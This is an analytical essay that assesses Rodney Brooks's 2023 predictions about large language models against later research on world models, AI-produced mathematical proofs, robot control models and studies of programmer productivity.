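# Rodney Brooks's 2023 essay "What Will Transformers Transform?" and how its predictions have held up

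## What Brooks argued and predicted in March 2023

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. It made LLMs famous, and within weeks people were announcing that human-level machine intelligence was close. The roboticist Rodney Brooks disagreed in a March 2023 blog essay, *What Will Transformers Transform?* He argued that people overrated both the usefulness and the danger of these systems. He expected valuable tools and a good deal of damaging misuse, and he thought the systems would succeed only with a person involved. The essay ends with nine predictions for the years to 2030. Brooks calls the systems GPTs, short for "generative pre-trained transformers". The transformer is the network design they use, published in 2017.

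Brooks joined the MIT faculty in 1984 and from 1997 to 2007 led its AI laboratory, then the larger laboratory that succeeded it (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). He also co-founded several robot companies, including iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His doubts drew attention because he had spent decades building and selling this kind of technology. The columnist Michael Hiltzik described him as "nothing like a Luddite".

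Brooks published the essay in March 2023, not in January as some references state. The archive of his site lists it under March, and in it he discusses OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in the week of March 13 and a warning that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave employees on March 21. He also quotes a line from his annual *Predictions Scorecard* of January 1 (Brooks, 2023), in which he wrote "Calm down people" and added that neither super-powerful AI nor an AI apocalypse was around the corner. At the time he thought there was little more worth saying about ChatGPT.

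### How a GPT produces text

Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program picks one of the likely tokens with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is" and the probabilities, which are invented for this example, are 0.80 for "Canberra", 0.12 for "Sydney", 0.03 for "Melbourne" and 0.05 for everything else combined. If the program picks in proportion to them, 12 runs in 100 will produce "Sydney", in a sentence as fluent as the true one. The wrong word then becomes part of the input at every later step, and the model may well continue with a confident paragraph about Sydney's role as the seat of government.

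This is a slight simplification for GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company first trained the model to predict the next token, then tuned it using human feedback, which improved its factual accuracy. But the tuning did not significantly change its exam results, so the abilities that impressed people seem to have come mainly from learning to predict text.

### The argument

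Brooks argues that people misjudge AI programs by inferring competence, a wide ability, from performance, success at a single task. People usually judge one another correctly this way. Someone who can discuss a radiological image, to use an example from his January scorecard, can surely also look out of the window and describe the weather. The inference is unreliable for AI programs, he argues, because a program's competence may be far narrower than any person's would be. He thinks people made this mistake when ChatGPT's fluent answers persuaded them that general intelligence was near. He also gives little weight to reports that GPT-4 felt qualitatively better than its predecessor, because he recalls people feeling the same way in the 1990s about chess programs that could search deeper than before.

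OpenAI's own exam results would have supported Brooks better than the anecdotes he chose. GPT-4 scored in the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam, but its rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, was below the 5th percentile. On the AMC school mathematics competitions, it scored 60 out of 150 on the paper for older pupils and only 30 on the paper for younger ones, a pattern few pupils would show. But GPT-3.5, the previous model, had scored in the bottom 10 percent on the same bar exam. That improvement is awkward for a sceptic because it suggests that narrow competence may still widen quickly.

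The boldest sentence in the essay is "GPT-n cannot reason, and it has no model of the world." Brooks uses "model of the world" to mean an internal representation of how things are and behave, and he argues that a GPT has only correlations between words. He illustrates this with an exchange that the economist Gary Smith had published. The user told ChatGPT that a table did not fit in a car "because it was too small" and asked what was too small. ChatGPT answered that the table was. The user then asked whether a smaller car would help, and ChatGPT said yes, but explained that the solution would be a car with enough space for the table. Anyone who pictures the scene knows that the car was too small and would not contradict themselves this way.

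The exchange is weak evidence for this claim, because it shows one model failing one question, while the "n" in "GPT-n" extends the claim to models that nobody had yet built. Brooks had complained in January that both admirers and detractors of these systems were cherry-picking. He attributes all the failures he reproduces to ChatGPT and none to GPT-4, whose release prompted him to write. Results from later models have seriously undermined the claim about reasoning, but the related claim about robots has held up better.

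Brooks has better support when he cites OpenAI's own warnings. OpenAI conceded that GPT-4 was "not fully reliable", that it invented facts and made reasoning errors, and that users should take care wherever reliability matters. Brooks calls the admission about invented facts "pretty damning" and points out that OpenAI did not specify whether the firm that builds a product on GPT-4 or the person who reads its output should take care. He also quotes the system card, a companion document about risks, in which OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 tended to "double-down on incorrect information", often more convincingly than earlier models. OpenAI's usage policies prohibited high-risk government uses, such as law enforcement and asylum decisions, and offering legal or health advice.

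OpenAI had spent six months reducing GPT-4's bad outputs, with real success, but Brooks argued that unusual cases are too numerous for a team to find and patch them all. Carmakers had run into the same difficulty with self-driving cars, and the dates by which their executives had promised them to consumers were years in the past. Brooks therefore expected reliance on GPTs to be fraught "for many years to come" unless developers boxed them in by surrounding the model with other mechanisms that restrict or check what it says and does.

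Brooks was careless about the size of GPT-4. He gave it as a "reported 100 trillion" parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), about 571 times as many as GPT-3 had. The figure matches a rumour that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called "complete bullshit" two months earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* and Futurism. OpenAI withheld the real number, citing competition and safety, and the GPT-4 entry in a transparency index of May 2024, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), still contained only that refusal. Outsiders could only guess. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) extrapolated from OpenAI's published performance curves to a size on the order of 17 trillion parameters. The slip barely affects Brooks's argument, since he did not think that size would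 cure the faults he described.

His main positive claim is that successful AI systems have a person in the loop. Sometimes this is a hidden operator, like the remote staff who take over when a hospital delivery robot can't handle a situation. More often it is the user, who understands a machine translation despite its mistakes or learns how to phrase a search query. Brooks also counts the viewer of an AI-generated picture. That definition covers almost anything made for human use, so his forecast that successful GPT applications will always have a person in the loop "in some sense" could hardly turn out false. The forecast can be tested if it is narrowed to mean that someone has to filter, correct or act on the output before it takes effect.

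One of Brooks's examples, chess, is doubtful. He states that human experts working with a chess engine beat any engine playing alone, but he cites no match or tournament. Such teams did well in the mid-2000s. Engines have since become so much stronger that a human partner may add nothing, so the claim needs newer evidence before it can support his argument.

Brooks then uses Amara's law to place GPTs in a longer history. Roy Amara, who headed a think tank, the Institute for the Future, observed that people tend to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Brooks lists about two dozen earlier ideas that people took as signs that human-level AI was coming, from the search algorithms of the 1960s through several generations of neural networks to IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. None lived up to the early hype, but he writes that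 almost all of them had a lasting impact in a form that nobody had first imagined. He expects that "much will come" from GPTs too. Amara's law is of limited use for forecasting because it doesn't specify how long the short run lasts, so the seven years to 2030 could fall in either the short run or the long run.

Brooks also asks whether he is wrong. Ada Lovelace, writing in 1843 about Charles Babbage's planned computing machine, observed that people first overrate a new subject and then, in reaction, undervalue it. Brooks was right to discount many earlier waves of hype, and he concedes that "perhaps" he is now discounting another out of habit, as a "grumpy old guy who thinks he's seen it all".

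The essay's examples of good use come largely from programming. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had described asking an early GPT which software libraries would suit a project. The answers did not have to be fully accurate, because Brockman could take it from there. Brooks had less success when he asked ChatGPT how to adapt a program of his to Apple's new M1 chip. It gave him several fluent paragraphs that were correct for the old chip and completely wrong for the M1. In both cases someone who knew the subject could judge the answer. The editor of a science fiction magazine was in the same position when submissions rose almost a hundredfold between late 2022 and February 2023. Chatbots had written most of them, and the editor had to pick out the human work.

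Brooks expects GPTs to be "completely bad" where nobody filters their output, and useful to anyone who wants to manipulate people with made-up evidence. He writes that originality will have to come from "some other sort of engine" attached to a GPT. He also expects that connecting a GPT to a robot will fail because of the symbol grounding problem, the problem of tying words to the things they stand for. A robot taking orders from a GPT would be like a person trying to understand Klingon, the invented language of *Star Trek*, from its sound alone.

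Brooks expected people to use large language models, but for narrower purposes and with more harm than the enthusiasts expected. He gave no adoption figures. He also disagreed with the alarmists, who he thought believed the hype too. If anything, he was a little more positive than in January, when he said only that the models "may find a niche".

### The nine predictions

The predictions cover the period "between now and 2030", and Brooks does not say whether 2030 itself is included. They concern GPTs, sometimes combined with image generators, and take in indirect effects as well as direct uses. In close paraphrase:

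1. Wikipedia, after years of derision as a source, will become the "standard rock solid authority on just about everything", because its human contributors have built a way of verifying facts amid the noise.
2. Any GPT-based application that people can rely on will have to be "super-boxed in", which will severely limit its "creativity".
3. GPT-based applications for creative work will go on having horrible edge cases that surface when least expected, and what they make will often arguably be stolen from the work of unacknowledged artists.
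4. No viable robotics application will harness the serious power of GPTs in any meaningful way.
5. It will become easier to build from scratch a software stack (the layers of programs on which an application runs) that looks a lot like an existing one.
6. There will be much confusion about whether code infringes copyright, and companies that certify software as free of unlicensed code will grow.
7. People will build surprising things with GPTs, good and bad, that nobody has yet talked about or even conceived.
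8. Campaigns of every kind, from political to criminal, will deliberately create incredible amounts of misinformation, and reliance on expertise will become more discredited as the noise drowns out any signal.
9. There will be new categories of pornography.

The predictions differ in how easily they could be refuted. The robotics prediction is the easiest to refute, since one commercially successful robot that depends on a GPT would do it, although a defender could dispute whether the robot met the terms "viable", "serious" and "meaningful". One can count code-certifying companies to see whether they have grown. It would be clear if Wikipedia had failed to become a universal authority, and surveys could show that trust in experts had held up despite a flood of misinformation. The prediction about easier software stacks could fail too, but it was cautious in 2023, when programmers were already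 telling Brooks that ChatGPT made them many times more productive.

Brooks's prediction about boxing in is important to the essay but hard to test. He does not specify how reliable an application must be or how to measure the tightness of the box. Almost every commercial product puts some checks around its model, so a defender of the prediction could credit any success to the box. Because Brooks predicts that boxing in will severely reduce creative power, the fair test is whether applications have become dependable while keeping a wide range of abilities.

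Predictions 3 and 9 could hardly turn out false. A few embarrassing outputs would satisfy the first half of prediction 3, and the second half is qualified with "arguably", so it holds as long as any artist is making the argument. Prediction 9 is hard to test because Brooks does not say what makes a category of pornography new.

Prediction 7 has come true in its ordinary sense, that the models would have unexpected uses, both good and bad. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, mentions lawyers' briefs and judges' opinions that contain precedents invented by LLMs and, on the good side, the rapid improvement of coding assistants. Taken strictly, the prediction is impossible to check, because nobody can list everything that anyone had conceived by March 2023. Brooks deserves no particular credit for it, because one could have said the same of nearly any general-purpose technology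 in its first year.

### How Brooks keeps score

Brooks is unusual among forecasters in publicly grading his own predictions. On January 1, 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review it every New Year's Day until 2050. The reviews have a following outside the field; the Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) centres on the sixth. Each prediction has a label such as "no earlier than" or "by" a given year, and Brooks later colours the dates to show whether he was accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

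The format favours a sceptic, since a "no earlier than" prediction comes true whenever progress is slow. One success under this format is also weak evidence of foresight. In 2018 Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and that someone had already published papers on it. Brooks (2024) said large language models had fulfilled this prediction, but admitted to luck; a year earlier, his candidate had been neuro-symbolic AI. Brooks (2025) added a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that seem to have arrived early but depend on human help behind the scenes. The main example is driverless taxis with remote staff.

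Brooks does not grade the nine predictions of March 2023 in the AI sections of his scorecards for 2024, 2025 and 2026. In spring 2025, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he made five new predictions that run to January 1, 2036. One of them restates prediction 2, that LLMs will have "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in". He stood by it in his first review of the new set in January 2026, writing that boxing the models in improves them and that more training does not necessarily do so. In mid-2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) listed what he would score from then on, which was the remaining predictions from 2018 and the five from 2025, but not the nine from 2023. No title among his posts up to August 2026 suggests that he has graded the nine elsewhere. Anyone who wants to grade them has to supply the thresholds he left out.

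## Can the models reason, create and guide robots? Tests and demonstrations

Brooks claimed in 2023 that GPTs of any size could not reason or model the world, produce original work unaided, or usefully direct a robot. Evidence since then weighs heavily against his claim about reasoning, less clearly against his claim about originality, and least against his claim about robots.

### Do the models represent a world?

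It is hard to look for a model of the whole world inside a system like GPT-4, because nobody can list everything such a model should contain. Researchers instead train small transformers on a miniature world in which they know every state.

Five months before the essay, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a small GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. The model never saw a board or the rules. On new games, its preferred next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorization cannot explain this, because the error rate was only 0.02 percent when the researchers left out every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

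They then trained a probe, a second small network that predicts from the model's internal activity whether each square is empty, black or white. It was wrong on 1.7 percent of squares, while a probe of an untrained network was wrong on about 26 percent. When the researchers edited the activity so that the probe's output showed a flipped disc, they could steer the model's choice of moves. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that the model stores the state of each square in a simple form, as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and that plain vector arithmetic can change this stored state.

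So when Brooks claimed that a GPT has only correlations, there was already evidence against it. But Othello has 64 squares and fixed rules, and making legal moves is a weak test of understanding. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes legal moves more than 99 percent of the time because columns are rarely full.

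"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposed a stricter test. If two routes end at the same corner and have the same destination, a model with a coherent map should accept the same onward directions after both. The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi directions in Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their network. A model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path 97 percent of the time, but it did very badly on the stricter test, and its directions soon failed when the researchers forced occasional detours. A model trained on random routes did much better, but the map the researchers reconstructed from its directions still had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist.

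In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internals of the same kind of model and reached a different conclusion about the wanderer.

| Measure | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal (Vafa and colleagues) | about 100% | about 100% |
| Treats two routes to the same place alike, 1.00 being perfect (Vafa and colleagues) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
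| Valid routes with no detours (Vafa and colleagues) | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes with a random detour at 1% of turns (Vafa and colleagues) | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes with a random detour at 75% of turns (Vafa and colleagues) | 0% | 74% |
| Intersections that a probe can identify at least 90% of the time (Beckmann and colleagues) | 13% | 99.6% |

The wanderer's internal map is accurate, but the model sometimes loses track of its position. It represents thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions of internal activity, so the representations overlap. On long, unfamiliar routes, the signal for the true position weakens, a wrong intersection becomes more active, and the model makes a turn that would be legal there. Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the model uses the map by editing its encoded position. In 93 percent of 200 cases, the model then made the correct turn for the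 new position, compared with 8 percent when they inserted random intersections. Reinforcing the correct position during the detour test raised the share of successful rides from 63 to 72 percent, so losing track of position explains some of the failures but probably not all.

Their result does not change the finding that the model trained on shortest routes never learned a good map, or account for what Vafa and colleagues found in full-sized language models. GPT-4 solved every complete puzzle they set about seating three people in three seats. But it scored only 0.21 on the test of consistency, because when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often accepted different further clues after each. The training method matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a more accurate Manhattan map from a transformer that also learned to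 predict its own next internal state.

Brooks's flat denial is therefore wrong, because predicting the next symbol can produce an internal model that guides the system's behavior. Whether it does depends heavily on the training data, and a system with a good internal map may still navigate badly. Brooks had softened his position by January 2025, when he wrote in his scorecard that LLMs "seem to be able to infer a representation of some sort".

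### How the models learned to reason

OpenAI trained GPT-4 using text prediction and human feedback. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, developers added a large amount of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes out many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a version of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of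 every token in the right attempts and lowers it in the wrong ones. Nobody shows the model how to reach the answer, but in DeepSeek's experiment it learned to write longer chains of steps and recheck its work. Its average score on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71 percent.

At the end of 2025, such models were useful assistants in research mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao called 2025 the year "when AI really started being useful for many different tasks", though no single result had been a major breakthrough. That changed in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about distances between points. Quanta Magazine called the work innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians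 substantially improved on the result within weeks.

On October 6 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says about 4,000 problems were attempted, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Forty-two percent had a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

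These results refute Brooks's claim that "GPT-n cannot reason." His evidence was that ChatGPT gave wrong answers to easy questions. By the same standard, right answers to questions that had defeated specialists for decades must count too. One could define reasoning as something only a conscious being does, but Brooks did not argue that.

### An original proof

One of the October papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game consists of variables that each take one of *k* values and constraints that each link two variables. For each value of one variable in a constraint, exactly one value of the other satisfies it. An example with *k* = 3 is "*y* is one more than *x*, counting round from 2 to 0". If all the constraints can hold together, a solution is easy to find by guessing the value of one variable and following the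 constraints to the rest. The conjecture concerns games in which *nearly* all of them can hold. For any small fractions ε and δ, there is a *k* for which it is NP-hard to tell games where at least 1 − ε of the constraints can hold from games where at most δ can. NP-hard problems are as hard as a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution.

The result matters because it implies that, for many practical optimization problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than the standard method gives is NP-hard, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Human experts were still working towards it. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) recounts how three of them hurried to publish their own milestone when rumours of the AI proof spread in September.

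Proofs in this field usually replace each value with a long string of bits, called a codeword. A test then reads only a few of the bits to catch strings that are not codewords. The choice of code is often the main idea. The standard "long code" uses 2<sup>*k*</sup> bits for each of *k* values. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, told him that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She had worked towards the conjecture for many years, and described the construction as recursive and unlike either the long code or its shorter successor. Lean has checked the proof.

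This is strong evidence of originality, since Moshkovitz knew the existing constructions well and had no reason to overpraise the model. She also complained that the paper was almost impossible to read without AI help, that many of its citations were irrelevant, and that it used earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results did not apply. Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently no human yet understood almost any of the new proofs. Brooks's distinction between performance and competence still applies, because a person who could find this proof could almost certainly explain it, and the model had not explained it.

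Other results were less inventive. According to Leech and colleagues, an October paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread, describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The sharpest complaint concerned OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, the kind of theory physicists use for the forces inside the atomic nucleus, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a committee of experts (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reported that the earlier work the construction relies on "is not properly credited". The committee had also found OpenAI's first formal statement slightly too weak to establish the announced result. It wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

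When a proof does not properly credit earlier work, its originality is harder to judge, because readers who cannot tell which ideas came from people may attribute too many to the machine. The theorem may still be new, and human proofs also build on earlier work. But the Yang–Mills proof is weaker evidence against Brooks than the Unique Games proof, whose construction an expert compared with earlier ones and found to be new.

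### Was it a GPT or another engine?

Brooks said that a GPT, being an auto-completer, would need "some other sort of engine" attached to it to do more than vary familiar themes. He did not say that machines would never be original, so whether he was wrong depends on what counts as another engine.

The case against Brooks is that these systems are still GPTs in his sense of the term, since he applied it to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which OpenAI had already tuned with a form of reinforcement learning. The later training changes the same network's parameters and doesn't add a separate system. The October results also relied little on systems outside the model. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of them came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computation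 as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

In Brooks's defence, predicting text did not produce these abilities by itself. Reinforcement learning added information about which of the model's own attempts succeeded, which no collection of text contains. Brooks's 2023 list of overhyped AI ideas included reinforcement learning and large language models separately, so he clearly regarded them as different technologies. He also wrote that GPTs would not become original "no matter how big", and the decisive change after 2023 was in how developers trained the models, more than in their size.

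Search and proof checkers are poorer candidates for Brooks's engine. Search helps only if one of the attempts contains a good idea, and a checker that rejects bad constructions still cannot invent a good one. More than half of the October problems also came without a complete Lean proof. Reinforcement learning is the only serious candidate, but it changes the GPT itself, so calling it "attached" is a stretch. Brooks's claim is wrong on its natural reading, though he was right in the narrower sense that making the 2023 models bigger would not have been enough.

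All this evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can often check whether an attempt succeeded. Brooks was writing about science fiction, which no program can check in this way, so a new code for the Unique Games Conjecture is little evidence of whether a model can write an original story.

### From words to movement

Brooks's argument about robots rests on the symbol grounding problem. A dictionary defines words using other words, so someone who knew only the dictionary could not tell which object in a room is a cup. A robot has to find the cup and grasp it. Brooks makes this point with a comparison to Klingon and concludes that "GPT+robot is only ungrounded symbols". He added that he had long doubted whether symbol grounding was the right way to think about the matter, but that it was good enough for this argument.

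One reader disagreed in the comments, writing that GPT-like models "grounded with large vision models" would be the most likely way to solve self-driving and then general robotic manipulation. Brooks replied that he wrote his posts, with arguments and references, to educate people who "see nothing but hype". He did not address the suggestion, although it raised a gap in his argument, since the Klingon comparison works only if the robot's model learns from words alone.

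Four months later Google DeepMind presented RT-2, an early vision-language-action model, which worked much as the reader had proposed. Its developers took a model that could already answer questions about pictures and trained it on recordings of people steering a robot arm. Each moment in a recording included a camera image, an instruction such as "pick up the apple" and the movement the person made. The developers wrote each movement as eight numbers: one to signal the end of the task, three for the shift of the hand, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. They divided the range of every number except the first into 256 steps and gave each step its own token. If the hand can shift between 10 cm back and 10 cm forward (an invented range), each step covers about 0.08 cm, and a shift of 5 cm forward is step 192. The model can then choose a movement the way it writes text, by predicting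 the next token. The robot carries out the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats.

This connects words to things, because in training "apple" appears with images of apples and with the movements that pick them up. Pretraining on web text and pictures seems to help. In situations missing from the robot recordings, RT-2 succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for a predecessor that had not started from a vision-language model.

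Later models score far higher on standard tests. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, changed how an open model called OpenVLA produces its movements. Its average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, rose from 76.5 to 97.1 percent. But Fei and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, found that modest changes to things like the camera angle or the arm's starting position cut success from 95 percent to below 30. The models also tended to ignore the instruction and do the usual task for the scene. This is close to Brooks's Klingon example, because the robot did the right thing in a familiar kitchen without needing to understand the words.

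### Robots at work

Prediction 4 is about viable applications, so laboratory scores cannot settle it. "Viable" should mean that customers keep paying for the robot because it does the job better or more cheaply than the alternative, including the cost of human helpers. "Meaningful" should mean that without the language model's pretraining, the robot would do the job so much worse that customers would stop paying. A warehouse robot that merely accepts spoken commands would fail this second test.

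In 2025 the most impressive systems were still demonstrations. The start-up Physical Intelligence used a vision-language-action model to make espresso for 13 hours and to fold unfamiliar laundry in a home for more than two. The length of these runs suggested some reliability. Agility Robotics had already found paid work for its humanoid robot, Digit. After a pilot in 2023, the logistics company GXO signed a multi-year contract in 2024 for Digit to move plastic tubs in a warehouse in Georgia, though carrying tubs along a fixed route hardly requires a language model.

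Driverless taxis, the application Brooks's reader named first, are the most serious challenge to the prediction. Waymo sells rides to the public, and in December 2025 it described a vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, as part of its driving system. The model is meant to interpret rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. The service is arguably viable, although Brooks would point to its remote staff. It is harder to judge whether the model's use is meaningful, because Waymo has not published how much worse its cars would drive without the model, and they were carrying passengers long before it existed.

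At the end of 2025, prediction 4 had not clearly failed, though Waymo made that debatable. It is undecided for December 2026. Demonstrations cannot settle it, and robot companies seldom publish the data that would: how often people step in, whether customers renew their contracts, and how the machine performs without its language model.

Brooks's reasons for doubt have changed. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, published in May 2025, he said little about symbols and more about data and hype. Generative AI could draw on existing text and video, whereas humanoid robot companies had to pay people to perform manual tasks and record them. He thought that a human shape misleads people about a robot, just as fluent language misleads them about a chatbot. That September, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that the recordings mostly lack touch, which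 human hands depend on. This is a better argument than the one about Klingon, because adding a camera does not answer it. It is also narrower, since it does not apply to cars or to robots whose work needs little dexterity.

By November 2026 Brooks was giving the technology much more credit. In *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, he says neural networks and reinforcement learning have had "tremendous success after success". He compares them to steam power, which transformed one industry after another for two centuries but was no use for aeroplanes. He expects that these methods "may run out of steam" too, and says that nobody knows when. In 2023 he had named specific things that GPTs would never do. His later warning is easier to defend, largely because he gives no date and names no task.

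## How people use the models at work: adoption data and workplace studies

Brooks's complaint that "the hype is overestimating the utility and the threats" is almost impossible to refute in general, because a sceptic can always find someone who promised more than happened. It can be tested where people made numerical forecasts that researchers could later compare with measurements, and most of that evidence comes from programming.

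### Users and paying customers

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Sam Altman, whose figure appears in DataReportal's *Digital 2026*. By early December 2026 it had more than 1.2 billion, of whom over 100 million, or roughly one in twelve, were paying, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) puts Google's Gemini app at 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, which implies about 650 million a year earlier. These are the companies' own counts. They can't be added together, because many people use both products, and they don't show what people used the chatbots for.

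Figures for businesses are vaguer. CTV News reported that OpenAI said in July 2026 its models reached more than two million businesses, but a firm could presumably count whether five or five thousand of its employees used them. Some of these customers were also pushing back against rising costs, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses*. Programmers are well ahead of other workers in adopting AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a Google report that put adoption among programmers at 90 percent in 2025. It also cites a 2026 figure of over 70 percent for daily use.

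These findings seem to conflict with Brooks's (2026) claim in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, published in August, that "software typically takes 20 years or more to scale up". He knows that an extra copy of a program costs nothing to make, but he argues that people cause the delay, because some firms wait to see how a new program works out for others and some don't want to change how they do business. His example is Unix, which Bell Labs began developing in 1969. Its free version, Linux, dates from 1991, and every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012.

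If scaling up means reaching a great many users, ChatGPT did it in about four years and Brooks's rule has failed. But his explanation is about firms rebuilding their business around a program, which takes much longer than trying one. Linux had to replace the operating system that a firm's other software already ran on, whereas anyone can open a chatbot in a browser and abandon it the next day. A billion users is therefore weak evidence of how far work has changed. Brooks and colleagues also recall a precedent from the 1970s to 1990s, when large computer investments raised productivity only where firms also reorganized work, taught new skills and decentralized decisions.

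### Slower, then probably faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best test of the hype about programming, a randomized trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The researchers recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for that task. The programmers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

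Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. For a job that takes an hour without AI, they would have believed it took 48 minutes when it took 71. Outside experts were even further off, with economists forecasting a saving of 39 percent and machine learning researchers 38 percent. These results illustrate Brooks's point well.

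The programmers defined each task before the coin flip, so longer code or one job split into several could not make AI look more helpful. But the study had only 16 programmers, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the extra time runs from 2 to 39 percent. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, so these programmers had a great deal of knowledge that the AI lacked. Only 44 percent had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that the result did not show that AI was useless in other settings, and that later models might well speed up the same people.

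That may have happened within months. In February 2026 METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, begun in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4 percent less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

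Trials of AI tools are hard to run when people refuse to work without them. Their refusal suggests that they find AI valuable, but the first trial gives reason not to treat such impressions as measurements. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial's result.

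### More code, but fewer extra releases

Two larger studies measured programmers' output. One, by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year. The researchers counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before someone merges them. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

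AI may not have caused all of that increase. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change in the same month among coworkers whose use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase at the level of use in April 2026. About 12 percentage points of that increase appeared when developers started using AI. The rest grew with use, but causation could run the other way, since a more productive developer also accumulates more AI-written code. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, put the average effect at 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

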